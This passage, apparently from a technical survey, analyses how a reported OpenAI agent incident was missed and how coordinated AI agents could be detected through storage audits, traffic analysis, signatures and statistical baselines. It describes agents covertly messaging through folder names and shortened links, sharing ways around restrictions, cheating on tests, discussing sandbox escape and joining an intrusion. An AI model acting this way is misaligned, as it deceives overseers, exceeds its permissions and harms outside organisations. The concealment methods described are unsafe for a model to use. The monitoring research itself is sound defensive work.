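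They also counted 10,323 "cascades", cases in which two or more agents used the same phrase of two to five words. Almost all were jokes and other text, but 317 concerned skills, which could matter more for capability. The phrases may not have spread from agent to agent, because copies of one model will often use the same phrase without having read each other. The data don't record which model each agent used, but according to elsiejang1, nearly all ran on Claude. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that only 1.5 per cent of agents named a model, and 89 per cent of those named Claude.

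### The German wiki

Agents have also met on sites that weren't built for them. From May 2026, OpenAI's agents edited DseWiki, a German programming site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They were working on timed web-research tasks and had no approved way to communicate. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) reports about 17,000 edits under more than 3,700 names. An agent could choose a new name each time, so the number of names doesn't show how many agents took part. The operator's identity is less uncertain than on Moltbook, since *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* (ICT Business) reports that 98.5 per cent of the edits came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI often uses.

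The agents shared answers to their tasks, along with ways around their restrictions. This could have raised their scores a great deal without enabling the group to do anything new. Suppose 50 agents get the same question, and each has a 2 per cent chance of finding the answer in time. If they work separately, on average one will succeed. If the first to succeed posts the answer, every agent that reads it in time can succeed too. Sharing can therefore raise the average score, but the chance that at least one agent finds the answer stays at 64 per cent unless the agents also divide up the search.

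Simon argues that the agents had built a social network, with norms and identities, much as people do when a disaster cuts off their usual means of communication. The comparison fits the way agents gathered wherever they could write. But Simon accepts that agents may have found the same channel separately because they had similar training or instructions. The wiki and the July message board also came from the same developer's models, so they aren't independent evidence that agents in general build such networks.

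Independent researchers have since found agents on at least 12 more websites (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*). These findings show that the wiki wasn't unique. They can't show how common the behaviour is, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many agents had the chance to write to a public site and didn't. The most striking details are also repeated most widely. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) mentions that agents called themselves a "swarm", but they did so in only three of about 18,000 posts.

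### Adding a control group

*Project Sid* (2024), an older simulation, included a comparison that the open platforms lack. Researchers put groups of 30 agents in a Minecraft village, with and without a component that let them form impressions of one another. Agents with the component settled into different roles and mostly kept to the actions that went with them, while the roles of agents without it were all alike and didn't last. This is fair evidence that the component caused the division of labour. But the village was a closed setting that the researchers had designed, and dividing up the work doesn't show that 30 agents could do more together than separately.

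The operator of an open platform could run a similar comparison. It could hide other agents' posts from a random half of the agents, or show that half old posts on unrelated subjects instead, and give both halves the same problems. Random assignment would spread the different owners, prompts and models evenly across the two halves, so the operator wouldn't need to know which accounts people were steering. The agents would need problems with checkable answers, which Moltbook never gave them.

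## Detection from shared storage, and why the message board was missed

OpenAI's agents wrote to one another in a package store that the company ran, so staff with access to the store could have read every message. Some of them came across the message board in late May and again in late June, weeks before the intrusion into Hugging Face. The main failure was that people who saw the board didn't think it was important, or didn't tell others who would have understood that it was.

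### The warnings from May to July

OpenAI's technical report records six points at which the company might have understood what was happening:

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | How they treated it |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using the board, and some forbidden internet access | An observation that apparently never reached security leaders |
| 27 June | A network alert that led responders to the board | Part of a test that could continue |
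| 4–5 July | An outage of the store, then signs of a break-in | A security flaw in the store |
| 6 July | A replacement store, with the known flaw closed | A fix, so tests resumed the next day |
| 16 July | Hugging Face's announcement of an intrusion | A possible risk to OpenAI's own data |
| 19 July | Unusual account activity connected with the store | Unexpected model behaviour, and a reason to stop the test |

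OpenAI says little about the first sighting. Someone watching a single agent could mistake a note in a shared folder for that agent's reminder to itself. But agents had already been exchanging notes for about two weeks, so a list of recent files showing which run wrote each one would have revealed a group.

A better chance came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool reported a port sweep, in which a program checks which services on a network will respond. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the store as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company "missed and failed to act on" several signs, and in this case it failed to act.

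OpenAI doesn't give the staff's reasons. ExploitGym is a hacking test, so suspicious activity may have looked like the test working as intended. But the agents were supposed to be working alone, so any message between them was abnormal, whatever its content. A rule treating any contact between separate runs as an incident would probably have changed the decision. Knowing about the May sighting might also have changed it, because two sightings a month apart suggest a recurring problem more than an accident.

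The store failed late on 4 July under the load from agents. WIRED points out that OpenAI doesn't explain why its alert came only the next day. According to OpenAI's timeline, responders noticed the strange activity while they were restoring the service, which suggests they first thought the outage was an ordinary breakdown. They then found that someone had compromised the store, and they repaired it.

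WIRED reports that Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, later wrote that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point". Other responders had identified the board eight days earlier. The July team could have found it without their help by checking what was filling the store. OpenAI preserved the old store's contents when it took the service offline, so the messages were presumably still readable.

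Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July didn't name an attacker. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but as a customer checking on its own data. Wijk and colleagues estimate that by the afternoon of 11 July, about 60 per cent of the messages and files on the board concerned the intrusion. Searching the store for Hugging Face's name or initials would have shown that OpenAI's agents were involved, but only someone who already suspected them had a reason to search. The companies made the connection on 20 July, when Hugging Face reported finding the address of OpenAI's store in its investigation. If they had compared addresses on 17 July, they might have made it three days sooner.

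The decisive alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, 54 days after the first sighting, and staff began stopping the test about five and a half hours later. The alert concerned account activity, not the content of the messages. OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the company's summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says they "should have".

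OpenAI is writing rules that make unauthorised coordination between runs a reason to escalate on its own. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. If the alert had counted as one of the most severe under the new rules, staff would have been expected to pause the run unless they could show in time that the alert was false.

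### What happened after the wipe

The replacement store came online, empty, at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. OpenAI had replaced the old one to close a security hole, and clearing the message board was a side effect. This created a natural experiment because it removed the old messages but left much else the same.

The agents that later used the new board started running at about 21:00 on 7 July. OpenAI's records show the first write to that board at 16:01 on 8 July, about 19 hours after the agents started and less than 63 hours after the new store appeared.

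That first write may not have been a message. Wijk and colleagues found that PHASEONE10841, the agent that started the main board, spent about seven hours experimenting with folders before it posted its request for help at around 23:00. OpenAI's records place the first write almost exactly seven hours before that post, so it could have been one of these experiments. Agents on the smaller, earlier board were in contact by about 17:00. Whichever of these events is taken as the start, agents had a working channel within about a day of being launched.

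After OpenAI deleted the board, agents in new runs rebuilt it. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* says the agents "re-created it by another method and resumed collaborating", which makes it sound as if the same agents came back. Earlier agents had written their messages in ordinary files, using a login that OpenAI gave to many runs. OpenAI withdrew the login, and the new agents put their messages in folder names instead.

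The wiped messages can't explain the new board. The model might have built it because it was trained while an earlier board existed. But the situation had also stayed much the same, with many agents sharing one store and stuck on impossible tasks, so a model that had never encountered a board might have built one too.

In its written reasoning, PHASEONE10841 treats the idea of sending messages as a discovery. An agent that had only memorised a routine would probably also have taken less than seven hours. Training may still have made the idea more likely.

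The channel did form much faster the second time. In spring, the first message came 22 days after the first file that agents are known to have written to the store. Learning could explain the difference, but so could the scale of the July test. A proper test would compare two versions of one model, one from before its first contact with a board and one from after, on the same tasks in identical empty stores.

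An empty store is also the easiest to watch. A program that reported every new folder whose name didn't match a software package could have raised an alarm on 8 July, more than two days before agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers.

### What the store held

OpenAI copied the contents of the part of the store that held the main board on 20 July. Wijk and colleagues sorted them as follows:

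| Contents | Approximate number of entries |
|---|---|
| All files and folders | 20 million |
| Names beginning with "zz" | 1.2 million |
| Pieces of about 6,000 files (within the "zz" group) | 1.05 million |
| Separate messages (within the "zz" group) | 63,000 |

A folder name can hold only a limited amount of text, so agents cut each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces. These pieces look like random letters and digits, and they make up 87 per cent of the "zz" entries. Most of the entries the investigators couldn't classify are probably also pieces of files.

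The other 18.8 million entries didn't look like deliberate communication but, judging from a sample, more than 90 per cent came from agents trying to cheat on cybersecurity tasks, and fewer than 5 per cent looked like ordinary use. That alone should worry an operator, and they can notice it without understanding any of the messages.

Readable messages made up only about 0.3 per cent of the entries. Someone who looked at 100 entries at random would have had a 27 per cent chance of seeing at least one, rising to 96 per cent with 1,000 entries. The messages were much easier to find with the agents' usual tool, which listed names in reverse alphabetical order. The agents probably chose "zz" to keep their messages at the top, and a person using the same listing would have seen them first.

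Some agents had gained administrator access to the store before OpenAI made its copy, so Wijk and colleagues can't rule out changes to the record, though they think significant changes are unlikely.

### Listing every place agents can write

An operator can look for places that could serve as channels before any agent uses them.

Reading the documentation probably wouldn't have been enough in OpenAI's case, because agents could create message folders using only the permissions they needed to install software. They also left messages in a second part of the store, in descriptive fields attached to files, and in the names of pages they requested. This one product therefore offered at least four places to write, although OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95 per cent of the agents' communication through the store.

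A practical test for shared storage would use two sandboxes. A program in one tries to write a random string to every service it can reach, and a program in the other looks for the string. The operator needs a list of reachable services and should repeat the test whenever the software changes. OpenAI says it is adding automated probes that regularly check its controls, and these could include a test like this.

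The test would produce many false alarms, since it shows only where agents could communicate. It would flag almost any shared cache, because one agent's download leaves a copy that the next agent can find. Closing every flagged place would stop agents from installing software, so the list of these places is mainly useful for deciding what to monitor. The test will also miss any place that agents can write to only through a flaw the operator doesn't know about.

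Outside services are a larger gap. According to a timeline by the software developer Simon Willison, agents began posting lists of links on the German programming wiki on 24 May. A moderator noticed them on 2 June and cleaned them up as spam, which was reasonable for someone who could see only the pages. Agents then made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. OpenAI would not have found any of this by listing every writable folder in its own systems.

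Wijk and colleagues say that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards, and cite the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, which describes agents taking unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a test. The institute gives models access to the open internet in such tests, and no operator can list every web page that accepts text.

### Looking for names that contain language

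Names in a package store normally consist of software titles, version numbers and strings of code. After the prefix, PHASEONE10841's first message began with "HELP" and ended with "SEEK_IDEA", a name no software package is likely to have. A simple program could compare each new name with a catalogue of real packages and flag the ones that contain ordinary words, especially requests and replies.

This requires only a list of names and the times they appeared. The investigators sorted most of the board's entries with text patterns of this kind, but they wrote the patterns after seeing how the agents wrote. A detector built before anyone had seen the entries would have to be more general and would make more mistakes.

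Suppose the method catches every message but also flags one ordinary name in a thousand. In a store with a million ordinary names, it would raise 1,000 false alarms. If the board has 63,000 messages, 98 per cent of the flagged names are real messages, but if it has ten, only about 1 per cent are. The method's flags are therefore least reliable when the board is new, which is when a warning would be most useful.

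Grouping similar names helps with this. If the first two letters of 20 million names were spread evenly over the alphabet, about 30,000 names would begin with "zz", but the store had 40 times as many. A program can detect this kind of excess without interpreting the letters. It should not search for "zz" specifically, because messages on the smaller July board didn't begin that way. Agents on the German wiki did use "ZZZ", but only because they had noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and wanted their backup copies to come last.

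Searching shared storage for messages between agents can also raise false alarms. Developers give folders conversational names, programs write error messages into caches, and agents that OpenAI has told to work together may leave each other legitimate instructions. An agent's notes to itself are harder to dismiss. When OpenAI reviewed its training runs, it found that unauthorised channels often began with one agent storing a note for its own use. Another agent found the note, realised another agent was there, and replied. A private note is therefore a false alarm when it is written, but it can later grow into a message board.

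This method will miss anything that doesn't look like language, including most of the file pieces in OpenAI's store. It would also miss messages that agents had compressed or encrypted, although their volume might still reveal them.

### Matching one run's writes to another's reads

A message written by one run is better evidence of a collective if a different run later retrieves it and then acts on it, because an unread message doesn't make a collective. The retrieval record also helps rule out a common cause, since agents that merely behave alike will leave no record of reading each other's messages.

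The store's own logs could supply the first two links if every run had a separate identity. But OpenAI had deliberately given many runs the same login, so the logs would have shown a single user reading its own messages. Agents could also write to the new board without logging in. The investigators therefore had to work from transcripts. They took 100 messages at random and had an AI agent search for the action that wrote each one. It found the exact action for 93 and the probable writer of six more.

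Searching for agents that used the message board worked better than searching for agents that did something wrong. The first 285 or so transcripts that OpenAI supplied came from a search for terms connected with the intrusion. Investigators looked in that set for the writers of 15 messages about the intrusion and found only three, while a more careful search by OpenAI found six. OpenAI then checked about 300 messages and estimated that the set covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity. A search for the board's location produced 1,196 transcripts, which together with the first set covered nearly all of the board's activity.

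The investigators traced reads by having a model pick out the most important messages each agent read or wrote, and then matching the two lists. The model also scored each read from 1 to 5 by how much the reader changed what it was doing. This comes close to testing for a collective as defined earlier, but the scores are an AI model's judgement and could be wrong.

The order of events also matters, because a write has to come before the read. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. Where such moments were frequent, the typical error was 12 seconds, but the worst error they found was about nine hours.

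Ordinary caching also produces false alarms. If one run downloads a package and another run then gets the stored copy, the log shows a write followed by a read. The operator can discard these cases if the file is identical to the public original. To avoid false alarms from legitimate teamwork, the operator needs a list of which runs may work together, so that only links between other runs raise an alarm.

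If a run gets a new identity after its machine resets, its old notes will look like messages from another agent. Two of the 100 sampled messages came from an agent whose machine had reset, and which later puzzled over messages it didn't remember writing.

Matching also depends on complete records. Resets had erased records of some activity, and other transcripts seem to end early. A program that one agent had left running sent one of the sampled messages hours after the last entry in that agent's transcript. Agents also exchanged some files through outside services. OpenAI's logs might show that an agent had connected to such a service, but not what another agent later read there.

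### The cost of reading everything

The investigation took three people six days on site and about $400,000 of model use, which OpenAI provided free. That is about $300 per transcript, or less than $6 per message or file on the board. OpenAI also raised the investigators' limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

Routine checks would cost less, because the investigators ran 12 separate searches over the full set of about 1,300 transcripts. Even if these searches accounted for the whole bill, each cost about $33,000 on average, or $26 a transcript. At that price, one search of the transcripts from a test with 20,000 agents would cost about $500,000. A large company could afford this after a serious incident, but probably wouldn't do it for every test.

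Listing names and comparing logs takes only ordinary software. An operator could run these checks all the time, trace a sample of messages when something looks odd, and pay a model to read only the transcripts of agents that used the channel. (Reviewing agents' reasoning as they work is another option, and OpenAI says its current system for this would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.)

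Relying more on AI models also doesn't guarantee a better understanding. The AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages, more than three people could check. One of the AI analysts left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation", according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*.

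The analysts were also reading messages written to recruit agents much like themselves. Wijk and colleagues worried that this might make colluding more salient to them. Cotra told Axios that the team doesn't believe the model deceived them but can't confirm this. Messages can't recruit a program that counts folder names, which is another reason to start with the simple checks.

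## Detection from network traffic and timing

OpenAI could have read every message in its package store, but a university network manager or the owner of a website that agents visit often can't read the agents' messages, because encryption hides the text or the agents wrote it on somebody else's service. They can still see which machine contacts which service, when, how often and with how much data. Security researchers have used such records for almost twenty years to find groups of hijacked computers, and parts of their methods also apply to groups of agents.

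### What an outsider can see

Routers can log a short record of every connection that passes through them. *BotMiner*, a 2008 study by Gu, Perdisci and colleagues, logged each connection's time and duration, the addresses and port numbers at both ends (a port number indicates which program or service a connection is for), and the number of packets and bytes sent each way. A day's records from a university computing department took up at most a gigabyte, so a network operator can store months of them.

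Encryption does little to hide the timing, volume and destinations of an agent's traffic, and these can reveal a good deal about the agent. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) found that timing and volume alone were enough to distinguish kinds of agent behaviour. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) showed that the sequence of websites a research agent visits, combined with the sizes and timing of packets, can be enough to infer its prompt.

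How much an observer sees depends on where they are. The manager of a network can see an agent on it contact both its model provider and the websites it uses, while a website's owner sees only the requests that reach that site. Monitoring software on the agent's computer can detect more. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) suggests a rule that flags any program that looks up a model provider's address and then opens a command line. But this software can't detect agents that run entirely in the cloud, as the agents on the German wiki apparently did.

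### How BotMiner finds a group

A botnet is a network of hijacked computers, or bots, that take orders from one operator. Gu and colleagues assumed that bots in the same botnet contact their controllers in similar ways and also do similar harmful things. Their system looks for machines that match in both respects:

1. It keeps only completed connections from inside the network to outside, and drops those to the most popular websites.
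2. It combines each machine's connections to one service over a day, and measures connections per hour, packets per connection, bytes per packet and bytes per second. It counts how often each measure fell into each of 13 ranges, which gives 52 numbers.
3. It groups machines whose numbers are similar. Two bots that report to different servers can therefore end up in the same group.
4. Separately, it logs suspicious activity, such as scanning other machines or sending spam, and groups machines that do the same thing.
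5. It checks how far the two sets of groups overlap.

For an activity group A and a communication group C, the overlap is

|A ∩ C| / |A ∪ C|

or the number of machines in both groups divided by the number in either. Suppose eight machines scan the same ports, ten communicate in the same way, and six do both. The overlap is 6/12, or 0.5. A machine's score is the sum of the overlaps for all its groups, including those between different kinds of suspicious activity. The system then sorts the machines with high enough scores into likely botnets, according to which groups they share.

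Both kinds of evidence are necessary because file-sharing programs can communicate much as bots do, and ordinary people, like bots, often download programs. Gu and colleagues ran the system for ten days in late 2007 on a network at Georgia Tech that carried 23 million to 110 million connections a day. The activity monitors produced about 1,700 to 8,300 log entries a day, but after the cross-check the system wrongly flagged at most nine machines a day, and none on three of the days.

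### What language-model agents change

Bots are repetitive because they run fixed programs. One bot in the BotMiner tests contacted its server about every five minutes, and a stealthier one waited a random time of up to ten minutes. An agent's timing depends more on its work. In *ANT*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded the traffic of 3,114 agent runs and found that it comes in bursts near the start of each step, such as a search or a page download. A website might therefore receive a few requests and then nothing while the model generates its next step, and the length of the pause will vary with the difficulty of the problem.

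Agents also vary their wording. *CoCoSpot*, an older method, relied partly on the sequence of message lengths to recognise more than 88 per cent of connections between bots and their controllers, with a false-alarm rate below 0.1 per cent. Message lengths are useful when bots exchange the same commands in the same format, but two agents asking for the same help will seldom write messages of the same length.

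Existing detectors have had mixed results on agents. Li, Gao and colleagues tested whether 13 of them could tell harmful runs from harmless ones. All 13 were right more than 90 per cent of the time, but 189 of the 209 test runs were harmless, so a detector that never raised an alarm would also have scored 90 per cent. Seven of the 13 missed more than half of the harmful runs. Website attacks produce distinctive traffic, and four detectors caught nearly all of them. The same four caught none of the cases in which an agent wrote malicious code or tried to escape its sandbox, activities that look much like ordinary programming from the outside.

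For *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded encrypted traffic between a model and teams of two to five agents. The teams worked on ten kinds of task, such as bug fixing and contract analysis. A classifier identified the kind of task from the traffic about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for random guessing. With the traffic of only one team member, it was still right 66.5 to 78 per cent of the time.

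Some of the teams had a central planner, and in others all the members could talk to each other. When Pouryousef and colleagues trained the classifier on one kind of team and tested it on the other, its accuracy fell from 83 to 52 per cent. How a team is organised therefore seems to affect its traffic, and an observer might be able to learn to tell the two kinds apart, though the researchers didn't test this. Their data also don't include agents working separately on the same tasks, which a detector of coordination would need for comparison.

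Similar traffic is good evidence of a botnet, because machines with different owners rarely contact an unknown server in the same way and also scan the same ports. It is much weaker evidence of a collective of AI agents, because agents that share a model and a task behave alike anyway. If one agent's traffic reveals its task, a thousand agents with that task will produce similar traffic even if they never communicate.

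BotMiner also treats each IP address as one machine. Agents in a data centre may share a few addresses, in which case many agents can look like one busy machine. They may also change addresses often, which can make a single agent look like several machines.

BotMiner's first step would discard much of the relevant traffic. The system ignores popular websites because botnet operators are unlikely to put their controllers there, but agents can communicate through any site that lets them write. It also ignores connections within a network, and the July message board was in a store that OpenAI ran for its own agents. An operator could remove these filters, but the system would then have to sort through far more harmless traffic. At Georgia Tech, keeping only outbound connections had cut the volume by about 90%.

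### Traces in public places

OpenAI's agents left unusually rich public records because they used other people's websites. *The Great Escape* (Fetterman, 2026), an analysis for Cisco's security research group Talos, identifies three signals that might help defenders recognise other groups of agents: activity that comes in bursts separated by pauses, the labels agents give themselves, and the results they store in public places.

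Burst-and-pause timing suggests that a visitor is an agent, but not that it belongs to a group. Labels are more informative because they can show how agents have divided up the work. But a label may only reflect the operator's instructions. PHASEONE10841's name, for example, came from its task, which it would have had even if it had never met another agent.

Stored results seem the most useful of the three, since other agents can pick them up. But the site's owner would need to check that a different visitor retrieved them, and shared cloud addresses make that hard.

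Fetterman calls the agents' activity "fully traceable through public records". This is too strong if it includes the July message board, which investigators could study only with OpenAI's help. Fetterman also warns that attackers' own groups of agents largely use purpose-built systems, which leave fewer of these traces. In the Talos Takes podcast episode *What sandbox-breaking AI swarms reveal about tomorrow's cyber threats*, the host said that recent intrusions with one attack tool, ARTEX, had similar characteristics. Defenders would probably lose public storage as a signal first, because an attacker with a private server doesn't need it. Burst-and-pause timing should remain useful for longer, since it comes from how agents work.

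Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published on 25 September 2026, shows how much public records can contain. Three of the researchers worked at a startup whose product OpenAI's agents had tried to use in June. While searching public tools that scan web links, they found about a dozen shortened links, each holding a fragment of code and pointing to the next. The reassembled text concerned Hugging Face's internal network, and a second chain of links referred to OpenAI's package store. The team then searched millions of links from the period of the intrusion and, in about two weeks, put together more than 80,000 pieces of code and data.

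The links' contents and dates suggest that OpenAI's agents made them. This inference is strong because Hugging Face, which hadn't known about this particular list, confirmed that the contents duplicated material its own investigation had already found.

The links are weaker evidence about coordination. They preserve what agents wrote, but not which agent wrote each piece or whether another agent read it. Some pieces could be decoded only with keys from other chains, which suggests planning, though a single agent could have written both the pieces and the keys. The figure of 700 agents in the intrusion comes from OpenAI's records, and nobody could have counted the agents from the links.

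The team describes its dataset as preliminary. It removed passwords, personal data and details of Hugging Face's systems, and withheld everything it hadn't decoded. Other researchers therefore can't tell what share of the total the 80,000 pieces make up.

This was a very late way to detect the group, since the links had been public for more than two months. The company that ran the link service might have noticed something in July from the number of links alone, because the agents created almost a million. Whether a million links would stand out depends on how many the service normally handles. On the nearly unused German wiki, even a hundred edits would have stood out.

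The end of the wiki activity was also a signal. Researchers quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026) say that the activity plummeted a day after OpenAI found out about it, and that OpenAI had probably intervened. Thousands of visitors that stop at once probably have the same operator. This helps to establish who is responsible, but not whether the agents were organised, because separate agents would also stop together if their operator switched them all off.

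### Agents that identify themselves

Website owners would have to guess less if agents identified themselves. Programs have long sent a name with each request, and an owner can also check the address that a request comes from. In *Message Signatures are now part of our Verified Bots Program* (2025), Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, considers both unreliable because anyone can fake a name, several services may share an address, and a service's address may change over time.

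In May 2025 Cloudflare proposed a replacement called Web Bot Auth. The agent's operator signs each request with a secret key, and the website checks the signature against a matching public key that the operator has published. In an example from the security company CHEQ, the signature covers the website's address and has an expiry time, so someone who copied it couldn't use it on another site or after it expired. Cloudflare first applied the scheme to bots that work for one company, then extended it in *The age of agents* to agents that act for individual users, for example by booking a flight.

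Adoption has been fairly quick. PPC Land's *Cloudflare unveils registry format for bot and agent authentication* lists Vercel, Shopify and Visa among the companies that have implemented the scheme. CHEQ reports that Google began signing requests from its bots and crawlers in June 2026, and *Verify an AI Agent* (2026), a practitioner's guide, says Anthropic and OpenAI use the scheme in production. It isn't yet a finished internet standard. In August 2026 a working-group draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that develops such standards, replaced Meunier and Major's earlier draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026).

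A signature shows who runs an agent but not what the agent is doing. Prosopo's *Web Bot Auth* (2026) notes that a verified agent "can still be doing something you do not want". An operator could also sign for all its agents with one key. A website could then tell that a thousand requests came from the same operator, but not how many agents sent them.

The scheme also depends on agents using the software that signs their requests. An agent that has found an unapproved route to the internet probably won't be using that software, and if it reaches a website through another service, its requests appear to come from that service. A missing signature isn't suspicious in itself, because people's browsers don't sign their requests either. Signatures still help narrow a search. If a site's owner sees many signed agents doing something odd, they know which company to contact, and they can concentrate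 their own checks on the unsigned traffic.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even a good detector will mostly raise false alarms if coordinated agents are rare. Take a million sessions, each a single visit to a service, of which 1,000 belong to coordinated agents. Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of these and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It flags

0.95 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 999,000 = 950 + 9,990 = 10,940

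sessions, of which only about 9 per cent are real. If an analyst needs five minutes for each, checking them all takes more than 900 hours.

These rates are not pessimistic. One of the better detectors in *ANT* caught 17 of the 20 harmful runs and wrongly flagged two of the 189 harmless ones. At those rates, about 7 per cent of flags would be correct. With so few test runs, the true false-alarm rate could easily be two or three times higher. The detector was also designed to detect harmful tasks, not coordination.

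Requiring a second signal can help enormously. Suppose the second is as accurate as the first, and the two make their mistakes independently. Only one ordinary session in 10,000 will then trigger both:

| Rule | Coordinated sessions flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Two independent signals | about 900 | about 100 | 90% |
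| Two signals that share a fifth of their false alarms | about 900 | about 2,000 | 31% |

However, the detector now misses about 100 coordinated sessions instead of 50. If only 100 of the million sessions were coordinated, more than half of the alarms would still be false, even with two independent signals.

The last row is probably closer to what an operator would get. Burst-and-pause timing flags agents of every kind, and harmless agents also label their work and store results in public places, as a coding agent does when it publishes a program. Two of Fetterman's signals may therefore appear together just because the visitor is an agent. This problem will grow as agents become more common. If one ordinary session in ten came from an agent, timing alone could flag about 100,000 harmless sessions in the million. BotMiner could use a second, different kind of signal because its bots sent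 spam or scanned other machines, but agents that trade answers on a wiki need not do either.

Coordinated agents are easier to detect by counting alarms per website than by judging each session separately. If the million sessions are spread evenly over 10,000 websites, the 9,990 false alarms come to about one per site, so 950 alarms on one small site would be obvious. Even ten coordinated sessions would stand out there, because they would add nine or ten alarms to the usual one. On a popular site with 100,000 sessions, they would be hard to notice among about 1,000 false alarms. Adding 950 alarms would roughly double that number, but so would an ordinary change that raised the site's false-alarm rate from 1 to 2 per cent.

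A site's owner could also test whether visitors are responding to one another by delaying new posts by random amounts. If agents are waiting for each other's posts, their next bursts of activity should come later when the delay is longer. The timing of agents that only share a model, a task or a schedule would not change with the delay. Nobody has to read the posts to run this test, but the owner would first need some reason to suspect that agents were meeting on the site.

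## Detection from behaviour and written reasoning

A company that runs its own agents can see far more about them than a website owner can. It knows each agent's model, task and budget, and it usually keeps a record of the agent's actions and written reasoning. It can therefore look for the effects of coordination without first finding the channel the agents use to communicate, which helps when that channel is somewhere nobody thought to check.

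### Four signs and how to test them

Each of these signs could also appear in agents that have never been in contact:

| What an observer sees | What else could cause it | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Many agents change course together | A new instruction, an outage, a shared deadline | See whether each agent changes after its own first contact or all change at one moment |
| Agents keep to different roles | Different tasks, tools or budgets | See whether another agent takes over when one stops |
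| A convention spreads | Copies of one model inventing the same thing | See whether arbitrary details match, and whether each user had read an earlier use |
| An agent succeeds where its solo record says it should fail | A leaked answer, a better prompt, luck | Rerun the task with no contact |

Moltbook's agents changed their behaviour at the same time in March, when daily posts fell by 48 per cent, but they had all fetched the same new instructions. If agents influence one another, they should change at different times, each after reading something.

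Roles are harder to interpret. On the July message board, long-running agents often became recruiters, and agents with little budget left became volunteers for risky experiments. An analyst could have predicted many of these roles from the budgets alone. Shuffling the records, as Riedl did in the guessing game, can show that roles are steady but not why they are. What happens when an agent with a role leaves is more revealing. The intrusion's eleven main coordinators all stopped early on 12 July, and by the next day an agent called CDA23 was directing others. This suggests that the group filled the vacancy, although CDA23 might have taken charge anyway.

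The spread of digital signatures on 13 July shows how to check whether agents copied a convention or came up with it separately. According to Wijk and colleagues, 19 agents published keys between 07:33 and 09:51. All of them could read the same warnings about impersonation, and signatures are an obvious remedy, so several might have had the idea separately. Most signed messages also had the same layout, which is better evidence of copying because the layout was arbitrary. But the investigators found these messages by searching for that layout, so they would have missed agents that invented a different one. The transcripts are more convincing because they show agents checking the first signed message, and one of them setting up its own keys because of what it had seen.

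### Comparing results with a solo record

To check for unexpected success, an operator first needs to know how often agents complete each task alone. If p_i is the solo success rate on agent i's task, the expected number of successes is the sum of all the p_i. When the agents succeed or fail independently, the standard deviation is

√(Σ p_i(1 − p_i))

If 400 agents each have a 5 per cent chance of success, the operator should expect 20 successes. If their results are independent, the standard deviation is about 4.4, so 38 successes would be more than four standard deviations too high, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. But if each pair of agents' results has a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation rises to 9.7 and the same result is less than two standard deviations too high. An operator who assumes independence when results are correlated will raise far too many alarms.

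A success could be luck even on tasks that no agent has completed before, which seem the easiest place to apply this check. If 100 solo attempts have all failed, the true success rate could still be about 3 per cent, and at that rate another 100 separate attempts would produce at least one success 95 per cent of the time.

An operator who checks the results every hour has a further problem, because a fixed threshold will eventually be crossed by chance. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, describe a standard remedy. The operator starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each attempt by

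probability of the result if agents are coordinating / probability if they are not

If the alarm sounds only when the score reaches 100, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 per cent, however often the operator checks the score. Suppose the solo success rate is 5 per cent and the operator guesses that coordination would raise it to 25 per cent. Each success then multiplies the score by 5 and each failure by 0.79, so three successes in a row would be enough to sound the alarm. The 1 per cent limit on false alarms holds only if the solo rate is right.

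When a surplus appears, coordination is only one possible explanation. The agent may have found a leaked answer. OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to recreate a software library, and was rewarded after it obtained the original and copied it exactly. The agent might also have had a newer prompt with better advice, or a larger budget than the agents in the solo record.

The operator can rule out most of these by rerunning the task several times with the same model, prompt, tools and budget, but no shared storage. If the agent still succeeds, it didn't need the others. If it fails, the operator can give a lone agent the messages as a file and see whether it then succeeds. Changing the details of the task in this second test would show whether the messages contained a useful method or only the answer.

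This check might have found nothing in July. Agents on the board could have passed supposedly impossible tasks, but many held back because of their false belief about the scorer. A group can therefore be very active with little effect on its scores.

The solo scores may also be too high. OpenAI's agents had been using improvised message boards since May, so some scores that OpenAI recorded as solo results may have included help from other agents. That would hide part of any later surplus over the solo baseline.

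### Before and after first contact

To separate influence from common cause, an analyst can compare each agent before and after its first contact with a message, and then compare that change with what happened to similar agents that were never exposed:

effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (unexposed after − unexposed before)

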